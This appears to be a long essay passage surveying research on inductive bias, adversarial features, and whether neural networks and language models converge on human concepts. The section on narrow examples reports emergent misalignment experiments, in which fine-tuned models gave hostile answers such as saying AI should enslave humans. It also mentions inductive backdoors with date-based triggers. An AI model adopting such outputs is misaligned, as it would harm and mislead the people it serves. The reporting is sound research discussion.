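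In one version, every image of a given class gets the same new label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". The training set then fits two rules, "call anything that looks like a dog a cat" and "call anything with the invisible cat features a cat", which give different labels to an ordinary photograph of a dog. Networks trained on such a set still learned to classify ordinary photographs to a useful degree, so they had at least partly learned the rule based on invisible features, even though a rule based on visible features also fit.

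In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner argues that this reopens a question that Quine's reply to Goodman seemed to settle. Quine gave a practical reason to trust the predicates that evolution has made salient to people, but he didn't show that other predicates fail. Buckner suggests that features like these might explain how networks predict protein folding better than specialists do. He also warns that some of them could be artifacts of the method, like a lens flare, which can show where the sun was but isn't part of the scene.

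The invisible features go on predicting labels correctly in new photographs, whereas "All emeralds are grue" makes false predictions after *t*. They behave like projectible predicates for which people have no word. This is evidence that a learner can predict well with concepts that no human uses, which weakens the grue objection for tasks where the facts determine the right answer. It doesn't help someone who wants her photographs sorted as she would sort them, since she would reject the network's label for the altered dog.

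*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as widely accepted and reproduces its main experiments. It also identifies a second kind of adversarial example, which exploits a quirk of one network. To distinguish the two kinds, the team trained four more copies of a network from different random starting values and checked whether an altered image changed the copies' answers too. When the alterations were very small, many of the successful ones worked only on the original network. Larger alterations mostly used features that the copies shared. The team also made alterations designed not to transfer to the copies. Random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes restored the original answer for these images about 86% of the time, compared with under 5% for ordinary adversarial examples.

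Another of the 2019 results has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set restricted to the features that an attack-resistant network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly resistant network. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and tested the network against attacks of a standard strength. It was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist attacks. They explain the gap by showing that the supposedly robust training images still contain non-robust features.

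Researchers also disagree about how alien the invisible features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of the same patterns that robust features capture, so they may be fragments of things people recognize. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges these features' usefulness, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

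### Texture or shape

In ordinary photographs, an animal with a cat's shape also has a cat's fur, so a network could learn to identify cats by either shape or texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. The figure was about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

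The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same type of network, trained on the repainted images, went by shape about 81% of the time. The researchers didn't have to give it a description of human vision, but they removed texture as a cue because they already knew that people go by shape.

Some later networks came closer to people without any repainting. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports 87% shape choices for a far larger network trained on billions of images with category labels instead of captions. Text may help too. *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (Gavrikov et al., 2024) reports that systems joining a vision network to a language model often go by shape more than the vision network does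 by itself. Rewording the question could also shift these systems' choices, though not to the human level.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, measured 99% shape choices for Imagen, a program that learned to generate pictures from captions. The captions may explain this result, but so may Imagen's scale or its training to remove noise from images. An ordinary network became much more sensitive to shape after training on noisy images.

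Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute the original diagnosis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other, and concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as short pieces of outline. If they are right, the networks still differ from people, who use the overall shape, but by less than it seemed in 2019.

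### Whether human-like generalization has to be imported

*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Sreejan Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether a network needs human language to generalize like a person. (This Kumar is not the co-author of *Thoughts on Human Models*.) The researchers first collected patterns that people find natural. A participant saw a grid of sixteen red and white tiles with one tile covered, and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The completed board then went to another participant with a different tile covered. As with the chains of students who adjusted vertical bars, repeating this step gradually replaces the starting pattern with what people expect. The researchers kept the 500 most frequent boards.

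The researchers needed comparison boards with similar statistics that did not come from people's choices. They trained a small network on the human boards to predict a covered tile from the other fifteen, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then ran the same chain with the network in place of the participants. The two sets had similar numbers of red tiles, averaging 8.4 in the human boards and 7.4 in the machine-made ones.

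The boards then became a search game. The player starts with one red tile showing and must uncover all the other red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. Someone who suspects that the red tiles form a line or a U can guess where to look next. Kumar and colleagues trained learning programs, called agents, on the human boards for a million games and tested them on new boards of both kinds. They compared each player with a simple strategy that uncovers tiles next to known red ones.

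People did better on the human boards, while the agents did better on the machine-made boards, although they had never trained on any. So training on patterns that people had chosen was not enough to give the agents the human bias. This counts against the idea that a learner automatically acquires human concepts from examples supplied by people.

The researchers then gave the agents something extra to learn. While playing, an agent also had to predict a list of numbers that summarized the hidden board. Training minimized

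$$L=L_{\text{game}}+c\,L_{\text{summary}},$$

where the second term is the error in that prediction and $c$ sets how much it counts. The agents differed only in where the summaries came from. Some came from descriptions by other participants, who had to describe a board well enough for someone to reproduce it. Others came from a template that listed the row and column of every red tile. The researchers converted both kinds of text into numbers with RoBERTa, a language model trained on human writing.

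DreamCoder, a system that searches for programs, produced two more kinds of summary. It had to find a program that drew each board, using a domain-specific language with operations for moving and turning a pen. In one version, it could save recurring code as a new operation if this reduced the total length of the programs and the library of saved operations. In the other, it could use only the original operations.

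| What the agent also learned to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made |
| The tiles of the board itself | No significant difference |
| Template descriptions | Machine-made |
| Human descriptions | Human |
| Programs with only the original operations | No significant difference |
| Programs with saved operations | Human |

The agents that learned from human descriptions did better than all the others on human boards but worse than the plain agents on machine-made ones. If the descriptions had made them better players in general, they would have improved on both. The template descriptions passed through the same language model but did not produce a human-like agent, so using a model trained on human text was not enough. Kumar and colleagues think the important difference is abstraction. People wrote about lines, shapes and letters, while the template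 only listed positions.

Programs with saved operations had the same effect as natural language, so language was not necessary. DreamCoder seems to have found some of the same abstractions that people use. One of its saved operations drew what a participant called a "U shape". When DreamCoder could save operations, boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs. Without saved operations, program length and description length were not significantly correlated.

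These programs still contained some information from people. DreamCoder found its abstractions by compressing boards that people had shaped, in a DSL that the researchers had designed. A further control would have it build a library from boards that people had no part in making. If that library also produced human-like agents, compression would be a sufficient explanation; otherwise, the saved operations must have brought in regularities from the human boards. The experiment shows that a designer can do without human language, but until someone runs this control, we won't know whether she can also do without human examples.

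The task is also very small, and "human-like" here means only that an agent does better on one set of boards than on another. Anything the agents learned from people was about which patterns of tiles look simple. That would help a machine predict what people will draw, but would do little to help it predict what they will approve of.

Other researchers deliberately build the human bias into their systems. The system in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) considers hypotheses in English, translates them into Python to check them against the examples, and uses a prior fitted directly to human judgements. The paper calls natural language "a vast reservoir of human concepts" and suggests that a large language model alone is not an effective inductive reasoner.

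Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, brought models' judgements closer to people's without training the models on human judgements. They had a language model write thousands of short scenarios, such as athletes winning and losing matches, each with a program that calculates what one should conclude from the evidence. They then trained two small language models to reproduce the calculated probabilities. On new kinds of sports problems, the models' estimates moved closer to both the programs' answers and people's. Correct probabilistic reasoning accounts for some of this gain. But the assumptions about how athletes and teams behave came from a language model, which had learned them from people.

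### Language models given ambiguous examples

A language model brings a prior from its training on human writing to each new task. Si and colleagues measured part of this prior in two versions of GPT-3, a base model trained only to continue text and a model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They showed each model 16 short texts labelled 0 or 1 and asked it to label others. In one task, every text labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could stand for the reviewer's opinion or for the subject. A favourable restaurant review would be labelled 1 under the opinion rule and 0 under the subject rule.

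Both models strongly tended to classify reviews by opinion rather than by subject, length or final punctuation mark. They differed on tasks with pairs of sentences, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the labels also matched the source of the text (government documents or fiction), the base model followed the source in about 88% of the cases where the two rules gave different answers, and the instruction-tuned model did so in about 29%. The instruction-tuned model more often used the distinctions that the datasets were built to study. Si and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on similar tasks during instruction tuning.

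They then tried to steer the models towards the less usual rule, such as one based on length or punctuation. The table gives the average share of deciding cases in which the models followed that rule.

| Help given to the model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels with a meaning, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction in words | 44.5% | 54.7% |
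| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Eight examples that contradict the usual rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row is the most relevant to programming by example. Half of the examples in that condition were incompatible with the usual rule, so a learner like Mitchell's, which only eliminates hypotheses, would have discarded that rule. The instruction-tuned model still followed the intended rule only about half the time. Si and colleagues think models may partly recognize a familiar task instead of working out the relation between texts and labels. A prior this strong helps when users want something ordinary, but it can override clear evidence that a user wants something unusual.

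The team ran these experiments in January 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the models of 2026 follow instructions. The comparison between the two versions is less dated, because it shows that further training with human instructions can change which of two rules a model infers from the same examples.

### Narrow examples and broad lessons

Training examples can also change a language model's character in ways its trainers didn't intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected. But about a fifth of its answers to a selection of questions unrelated to programming were hostile or harmful. For instance, it recommended dangerous actions or said that AI should enslave humans.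 The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave like someone who harms the people asking for help". The two rules lead to different answers on questions about other subjects, and there the model sometimes followed the broad rule. In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code, explaining that they needed it for a class on security, and the hostile answers did not appear. The code was the same in both experiments, which supports the idea that the model had picked up something about the intentions behind it.

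In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) examined why models learn the broad rule. They trained models on bad medical advice and found that they could confine the harm to medicine only by penalising changes in the models' behaviour on other subjects. The broad solution fit the training examples with a smaller change to the parameters and withstood random disturbance better. For these models, then, "give harmful advice" was a simpler rule than "give harmful advice about medicine only".

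How simple a rule is depends on the learner's vocabulary, and a language model gets much of its vocabulary from human writing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looked for patterns of internal activity that changed with this kind of training. One of the most important patterns was strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made an affected model give fewer of them. So the model already had something like a predicate for a kind of person, and it could easily account for the training examples by projecting that predicate.

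In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and several of the same collaborators report a more innocent case, in which they trained a model to give the names that nineteenth-century naturalists used for birds. The model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a recent invention. A person who saw only the list of birds would probably guess that the task was to give old bird names. Training on human text therefore supplies human concepts but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the rule people would infer. Developers can train a model to follow a rule that changes on a certain date, but models do not learn such rules by default.

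These results bear on Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can interpret a designer's examples as evidence about what sort of person would have produced them, even if the task specification contains no natural language. FlashFill cannot make this mistake, because its DSL has no operation that represents a kind of person.

### Simple explanations

If models chose the simplest rule in any reasonable vocabulary, designers could rely on that to exclude many unwanted rules. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests this with small invented worlds. Each world specifies which kinds its creatures belong to, which kinds belong to larger kinds, and what properties individual creatures have. The researchers remove some of the general facts and ask the model for hypotheses that would explain the observations. The kinds have made-up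 names such as "wumpus", so the model can't rely on facts about real animals.

An answer can explain every observation without being the simplest. In an example that uses real animals, the best explanation contains "all rodents are mammals". A model might propose "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" instead. To measure the difference, Sun and Saparov count how often each hypothesis does some work in explaining the observations. For a set of hypotheses $H$ that explains them all, and the simplest set $H^*$, the quality score is

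$$q(H)=\frac{\text{average uses per hypothesis in }H}{\text{average uses per hypothesis in }H^*}.$$

In the animal example, the best explanation has three hypotheses used nine times in total, an average of 3 uses each. A wordier explanation has five hypotheses used ten times, an average of 2 each, so it scores about 0.67. An explanation that misses any observation scores zero.

When only one fact was missing from a world with few levels, all the models gave the simplest explanation more than 80% of the time. With several missing facts and more levels, they often still found explanations that accounted for the observations, but rarely the simplest ones. The newer reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 did much better than the older Llama 3. In the simpler worlds, their explanations accounted for the observations almost every time but were less often the simplest, and this gap remained as the worlds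 became more complex. Some wrong answers repeated an observation as a hypothesis, and others reversed the relation between two kinds, claiming that all mammals are cats.

The models' errors are mostly unlike grue. The models gave piecemeal explanations and overlooked general ones, but Sun and Saparov do not report that they proposed rules that change after some arbitrary point. It is unclear whether the models lacked a preference for simplicity or just failed to find the simpler answer in a large search. The test also supplies the vocabulary. The rule about rodents is short only because "rodent" is already one of the kinds in the example.

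### Sums longer than the training examples

Kripke's sceptic asked what makes "plus" mean addition instead of a rule that agrees with addition on every sum done so far. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, turned this question into tests for ten language models. In one test, a model reads a word problem, writes a formula for it, and then applies that formula to a second problem with a different story and different numbers. When two versions of the Qwen3 model solved the second problem directly, the larger succeeded 91.6% of the time and the smaller 90.2%. When they had to use their own formula, the rates were 86.9% and 72.0%.

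Harder numbers reduced these rates further. The larger model wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems, and it got 181 of those right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the most extreme ones. In another test, the researchers gave the models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit. The same model's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Even at five digits, it followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct sums.

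Barman and colleagues also trained smaller models on addition and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. The table gives results for the smallest Qwen3 model, which was trained on numbers of up to 20 digits.

| Version of the model | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Extra information about each number's value | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
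| Markers for the column of each digit | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Barman and colleagues interpret the sudden fall as a failure to learn the rule of addition. Their scores don't show that the model learned a different rule. A network that had learned something like quus would answer long sums systematically, just as Kripke's invented function always gives 5 for them. The tests measure only how many answers are correct, so they can't distinguish a rival rule from a breakdown. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may fail because it cannot represent longer numbers well, whatever rule it has learned. People who know how to add also make mistakes when they have to keep track of 35 digits without paper.

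The column markers are more informative about the grue objection. They show which digits line up, but not how to add or carry. The model trained on the same kind of sums with and without the markers, but generalized much further with them, and Barman and colleagues conclude that this added bias accounts for most of the generalization. The bias is useful, yet it contains almost no information about people. Although decimal notation is a human invention, knowing how its columns line up would not help a machine predict what anybody wants.

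## Evidence on whether different learners form the same concepts

People who already knew how addition works supplied the column markers that helped small models add long numbers. Designers would not have to give such help if the world led different learners to the same concepts. A machine that studied metals could then share the concept of conductivity with the chemist using the machine, without having learned anything about her. Lewis hoped for something similar from his natural properties, and researchers have since tried to prove when concepts must match and to measure whether they do.

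### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. In 2021 he divided it into three claims. The first is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information, so a short summary can predict those effects. For example, a room full of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting whether it will warm the room next door requires little more than its temperature. The second claim is that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and the third is that a wide range of learners will learn to use roughly the same ones.

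If Wentworth is right, a learner's bias could favour human concepts without containing any information about humans. He and David Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. This fits Wentworth's hypothesis, but it also fits Quine's view that babies inherit a sense of similarity, which another kind of learner might lack.

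### When one learner's concepts translate into another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a learner can be sure that its concepts translate into those of another learner. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$, such as the detailed states of separate regions of a gas. Each model contains a latent variable $\Lambda$, a quantity that the learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain the observations.

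Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions:

$$P(X\mid \text{Alice's model})=P(X\mid \text{Bob's model}).$$

They also assume that each learner's latent accounts for every connection between the observations. For someone who knows $\Lambda$, one observation then gives no further information about another. They call this condition mediation:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_{j}P(X_j\mid\Lambda).$$

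A natural latent must also satisfy a redundancy condition. In a later version of *Natural Latents*, this means that the latent can be worked out from any single observation, so that $\Lambda=f_j(X_j)$ for every $j$. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. It can be worked out from any one region of the gas, and once it is known, the motion of the molecules in one corner gives almost no further information about their motion in a distant corner.

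The theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The case of two observations shows why. Suppose Alice can work out her latent from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so her two calculations are independent as well. Yet they always give the same answer, which is possible only if the answer doesn't vary once Bob's latent is fixed, so her latent is a function of his.

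For the converse, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since fixing either one leaves no connection between them to explain. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if she could recover her latent from each variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem guarantees a translation in only one direction. Bob may keep track of many things that Alice ignores, and she can recover his latent from hers only if his is natural too. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so Alice and Bob would still have to find it.

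The March 2025 version used a weaker redundancy condition, under which Alice can drop any one observation without losing information about the latent. This condition covers more cases but gives a weaker guarantee, because two natural latents may contain different random noise. Wentworth and Lorell later thought they had proved that whenever a latent meets the weaker condition, there is also a latent that meets the stricter one. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question is still open.

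### A coin's bias from two batches of flips

Few things are exact natural latents, but the theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The coin's bias, $\theta$, is its unknown probability of landing heads. Given $\theta$, the flips are independent, so $\theta$ satisfies mediation exactly.

A single flip gives very little information about $\theta$, so the bias fails the redundancy condition if each flip counts as one observation. It comes much closer to meeting the condition if each batch counts as one. For a coin with $\theta=0.7$, a batch will contain about 700 heads, with a standard deviation of about 14.5, so an estimate from either batch alone will usually be within 0.03 of $\theta$. Bob might describe the coin by its odds, 7 to 3, or just memorize the first batch. Carol could recover a good estimate of $\theta$ from either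 the odds or the memorized batch.

The later version of *Natural Latents* quantifies the error for a simpler quantity, the median of a batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Two batches will almost always have the same median unless $\theta$ is close to one half. Since a batch locates $\theta$ to within about 0.03, the median is in doubt for about 6% of the possible biases, and its uncertainty there is up to one bit. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, this suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives roughly 0.058, so anyone who knows the bias almost always knows the median too.

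### Whether "grue" meets the conditions

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss grue, so applying their conditions to it goes beyond their paper. Suppose a mine contains emeralds of unknown colour, and someone will examine one batch before *t* and another after. One learner expects both batches to have the same colour, while a second expects both to be grue or both to be bleen.

| | If the first batch is green | If the first batch is blue | What either batch reveals |
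|---|---|---|---|
| First learner expects the second batch to be | green | blue | whether the mine's emeralds are green or blue |
| Second learner expects the second batch to be | blue | green | whether the mine's emeralds are grue or bleen |

In the first learner's model, "green or blue" satisfies both mediation and redundancy, because it accounts for the whole connection between the two batches and can be learned from either batch. "Grue or bleen" satisfies both conditions in the second learner's model for the same reason, so the conditions give no grounds for preferring green.

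These learners differ in their predictions, but the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on theirs. So it applies only once the learners have settled the grue problem in the same way. If they agree about the second batch, the grue vocabulary is harmless. A learner who says that the later emeralds will be "bleen" expects green stones, and we can translate between the two languages using Goodman's table of stones.

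The theorem answers a different worry, which Wentworth and Lorell trace to Quine, that two learners could make identical predictions while using unrelated concepts. This matters to a chemist who wants to understand what her machine has found, but it helps less with telling the machine what to do. The rule that a spreadsheet user has in mind accounts for all her outputs, but neither "AL" nor "AT" shows whether that rule is "first letter of each word" or "all capital letters", so the rule fails the redundancy condition. Two long batches of names, with many containing a lowercase "van", would each reveal the rule, but she has typed only two rows.

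### An exchange about pointing at patterns

A critic raised a similar problem with Wentworth in an online discussion of how an AI might learn a concept like "tree" from examples labelled by people. Wentworth held that such labels point to a real pattern in the world. The critic replied that patterns can be matched to labels in more than one way. A designer still has to choose a universal machine and set the level of abstraction at which people are likely to be speaking. When labels are few, different choices can produce different categories.

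Wentworth answered that the universe is full of real patterns. Different algorithms may classify things differently at any given moment, but he expected a fairly large class of them to converge over time because they all learn from the same universe. He also proposed a way to check a concept. To the extent that a log is a tree, one can learn general facts about trees by studying logs, then check those facts against more trees. He conceded that an arbitrary architecture would not succeed with a realistic amount of data, and called finding one that fits the structure of the universe a key problem.

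This handles the choice of universal machine about as well as the invariance theorem does, since in both cases the differences shrink only as data accumulate. It doesn't determine which level of abstraction a word refers to. "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" all support good predictions, so a learner that knew all of zoology would still have to guess what Mr. Frog meant by "fep". The critic similarly argued that nobody can judge whether a method learns human values well without a standard that already refers to those values. Wentworth replied that by "performs well" he had meant only that the method learns patterns present in the world.

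### Measuring whether networks agree

Researchers can also check whether existing learners have converged. A trained network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. Two networks' lists may differ in length and order, so researchers usually compare which inputs have similar representations within each network.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, did this with pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each of the $n$ pairs, let $N^{V}_k(i)$ be the $k$ pairs whose pictures the vision model places closest to picture $i$, and let $N^{L}_k(i)$ be the $k$ pairs whose captions the language model places closest to caption $i$. The score is the average overlap:

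$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^{V}_k(i)\cap N^{L}_k(i)|}{k}.$$

With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, two unrelated sets of representations would score about 0.01 on average. Huh and colleagues found scores that rose to about 0.16, which means the two models agreed on between one and two neighbours out of ten. The researchers leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

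Language models that were better at predicting text did score higher on similarity to the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could handle more kinds of task also resembled each other more. Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

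"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" includes a small experiment that derived an arrangement of colours from how often pixels of different colours occur together in photographs, and compared it with the arrangement language models learn from text. Both roughly matched the one people perceive. This is some evidence that a learner could group shades of green together by studying images alone, although people took the photographs and may have influenced the result through what they chose to photograph.

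Huh and colleagues explain the convergence with an idealized proof. Consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together in time. At its best, the similarity it assigns to them is

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of their occurring together and $c$ is a constant. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities. Real captions leave a great deal out, and no photograph conveys a belief in freedom of speech. In line with this, more detailed captions produced better alignment.

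They also limit the hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a system built for one purpose may find shortcuts that have little to do with a general picture of reality. The hypothesis therefore gives little support to the hope that a domain-restricted AI will acquire human concepts on its own.

### Corrections to the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. A common measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks' similarities over all pairs of inputs at once. For unrelated networks, its average is above zero and grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers representing each input and $n$ is the number of inputs. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually report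 the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and more layers give more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, found the best match between layers again, and repeated this many times. If $c$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, a real score $s$ becomes

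$$\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

For example, the correction lowers a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 to about 0.07. It was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (all similarities) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
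| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that they are converging on the overall arrangement of inputs. They describe this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, because networks with identical arrangements would also have identical neighbours.

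*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbours are a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore uses a global measure that also ignores exact distances. This measure joins all 1,024 inputs into a single tree for each model, using the shortest possible links, and then counts how many of the 1,023 links two models have in common. All 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

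You and colleagues then reduced the credit for a shared neighbour or link when the models disagreed about its length. If the two normalized distances are $D_X$ and $D_Y$, the link counts for

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. When one distance is 10% longer than the other, the link keeps about 91% of its credit at $\tau=1$ and 39% at $\tau=0.1$. At $\tau=0.1$, average scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for the tree, and at $\tau=0.01$ both fell to about 6%. Some decline was inevitable, because the formula can only take credit away. But the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

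So these models agree more on which things are alike than on how alike they are. A learner could agree with its user that terriers are more like dalmatians than horses are and still not know whether she calls terriers feps.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have not reached a consensus on what models are converging on, and suggests that the choice of test inputs affects how similar two models look.

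### Similarity and content

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even a high similarity score would not show what a network's internal states represent. They rely on the disjunction problem, an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an animal has a certain internal state whenever it sees a dog, and occasionally when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog", with occasional errors, or "dog or horse in poor light", with none, and a record of when it occurs can't show which. Two networks might share this state and score highly for similarity, but we still wouldn't know which of the two it means.

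"Grue" is an extreme case of the same difficulty, although Landau and Keren do not mention it. Every picture in an existing test set comes from before *t*. If one network had a feature that tracked green and another had one that tracked grue, the features would respond identically to all the pictures, and the networks could get a perfect score.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie the content of a state to its function in the system. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, a state can acquire its function through learning, when using it in a certain way reliably leads to success. Researchers would then have to trace how a network uses a state, not just record when the state occurs. This could well separate "dog" from "dog or horse in poor light", since a network that has to find dogs fails when it responds to a horse. But it would not separate green from grue, and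 neither could natural selection.

### Shared constraints

Learners might also form similar concepts for reasons other than learning about the same world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that existing hardware favours certain designs. The networks they compared had learned mostly from photographs that people chose to take and text that people wrote, so two networks might have similar concepts because both acquired them from people.

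Different learners may converge on the same abstractions, as species sometimes converge on the same traits. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved similar eyes because they faced a similar optical problem, while many animals in dark caves have lost their eyes. If concepts work like this, learners with similar tasks and limitations will share them, and a machine whose tasks and limitations are very different from ours may not share our concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's explanation of why learners would adopt natural latents also depends partly on limitations. A natural latent contains the least information that can mediate between the observations, so a system that can pass on only a little information will tend to use it. A system with unlimited memory, however, could keep every observation, such as each flip of a coin, instead of only the natural latent.

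Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found signs that a shared design explains some of the resemblance between language models. They compared 16 models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. On the CKA similarity measure, untrained models with random parameters resembled each other more (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so a high score is not by itself evidence that two models have learned the same things.

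They also divided each model's layers at the point where they could first detect whether its answer would be right. The models' average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. These figures come from the measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so their absolute size means little. But a language model's layers usually all have the same width, so width alone doesn't easily explain such a large drop. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share ways of encoding a question more than ways of answering it. This would mean that a machine could represent "Ludwig van Beethoven" much as a spreadsheet user does and still apply a different rule to it.

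### Models of molecules and materials

A domain-restricted AI would learn mostly from physical data, so scientific models are a better test than models trained on captions and photographs. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Many were trained on quantum-mechanical simulations to predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. Others read a molecule as a string of characters or a protein as a sequence of amino acids. The researchers also included three general language models, each tested with several kinds of prompt.

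Models that received very different descriptions of the same molecules still represented them in similar ways. The similarity between models that read strings and models that read atomic positions was higher than the best figures Huh and colleagues had reported for language and vision. The similarity between protein models that read sequences and those that read structures was nearly twice as high again. The better a materials model predicted energy, the more closely it resembled the most accurate model in the study. We would expect this if physics favours certain concepts. People's opinions had very little to do with the training data, although the chemists' choice of which substances to simulate reveals a little about their interests.

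Some of the agreement depends on a bias that has nothing to do with people. Rotating a molecule in empty space doesn't change its energy, so a correct energy function satisfies $E(Rx)=E(x)$ for every rotation $R$ of the atomic positions $x$. Some designers build this symmetry into a model's structure. The designers of the Orb V3 family instead trained some versions to respect it approximately. Those versions closely resembled the models with built-in symmetry, while a version without this training did not. Designers can justify this bias from physics, and it helps determine which representation a model learns.

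However, a model called MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that its solution works only for a narrow range of molecules, because an Orb V3 model did substantially better on a more varied test. If they are right, a machine that performs well within a narrow field may have concepts that no other learner shares.

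On materials like those in the training data, models with different structures trained on the same dataset resembled each other more than models with the same structure trained on different datasets. On large molecules unlike anything in their training data, nearly all the models became very similar, but their predictions were poor. They were similar because they had all lost much the same information.

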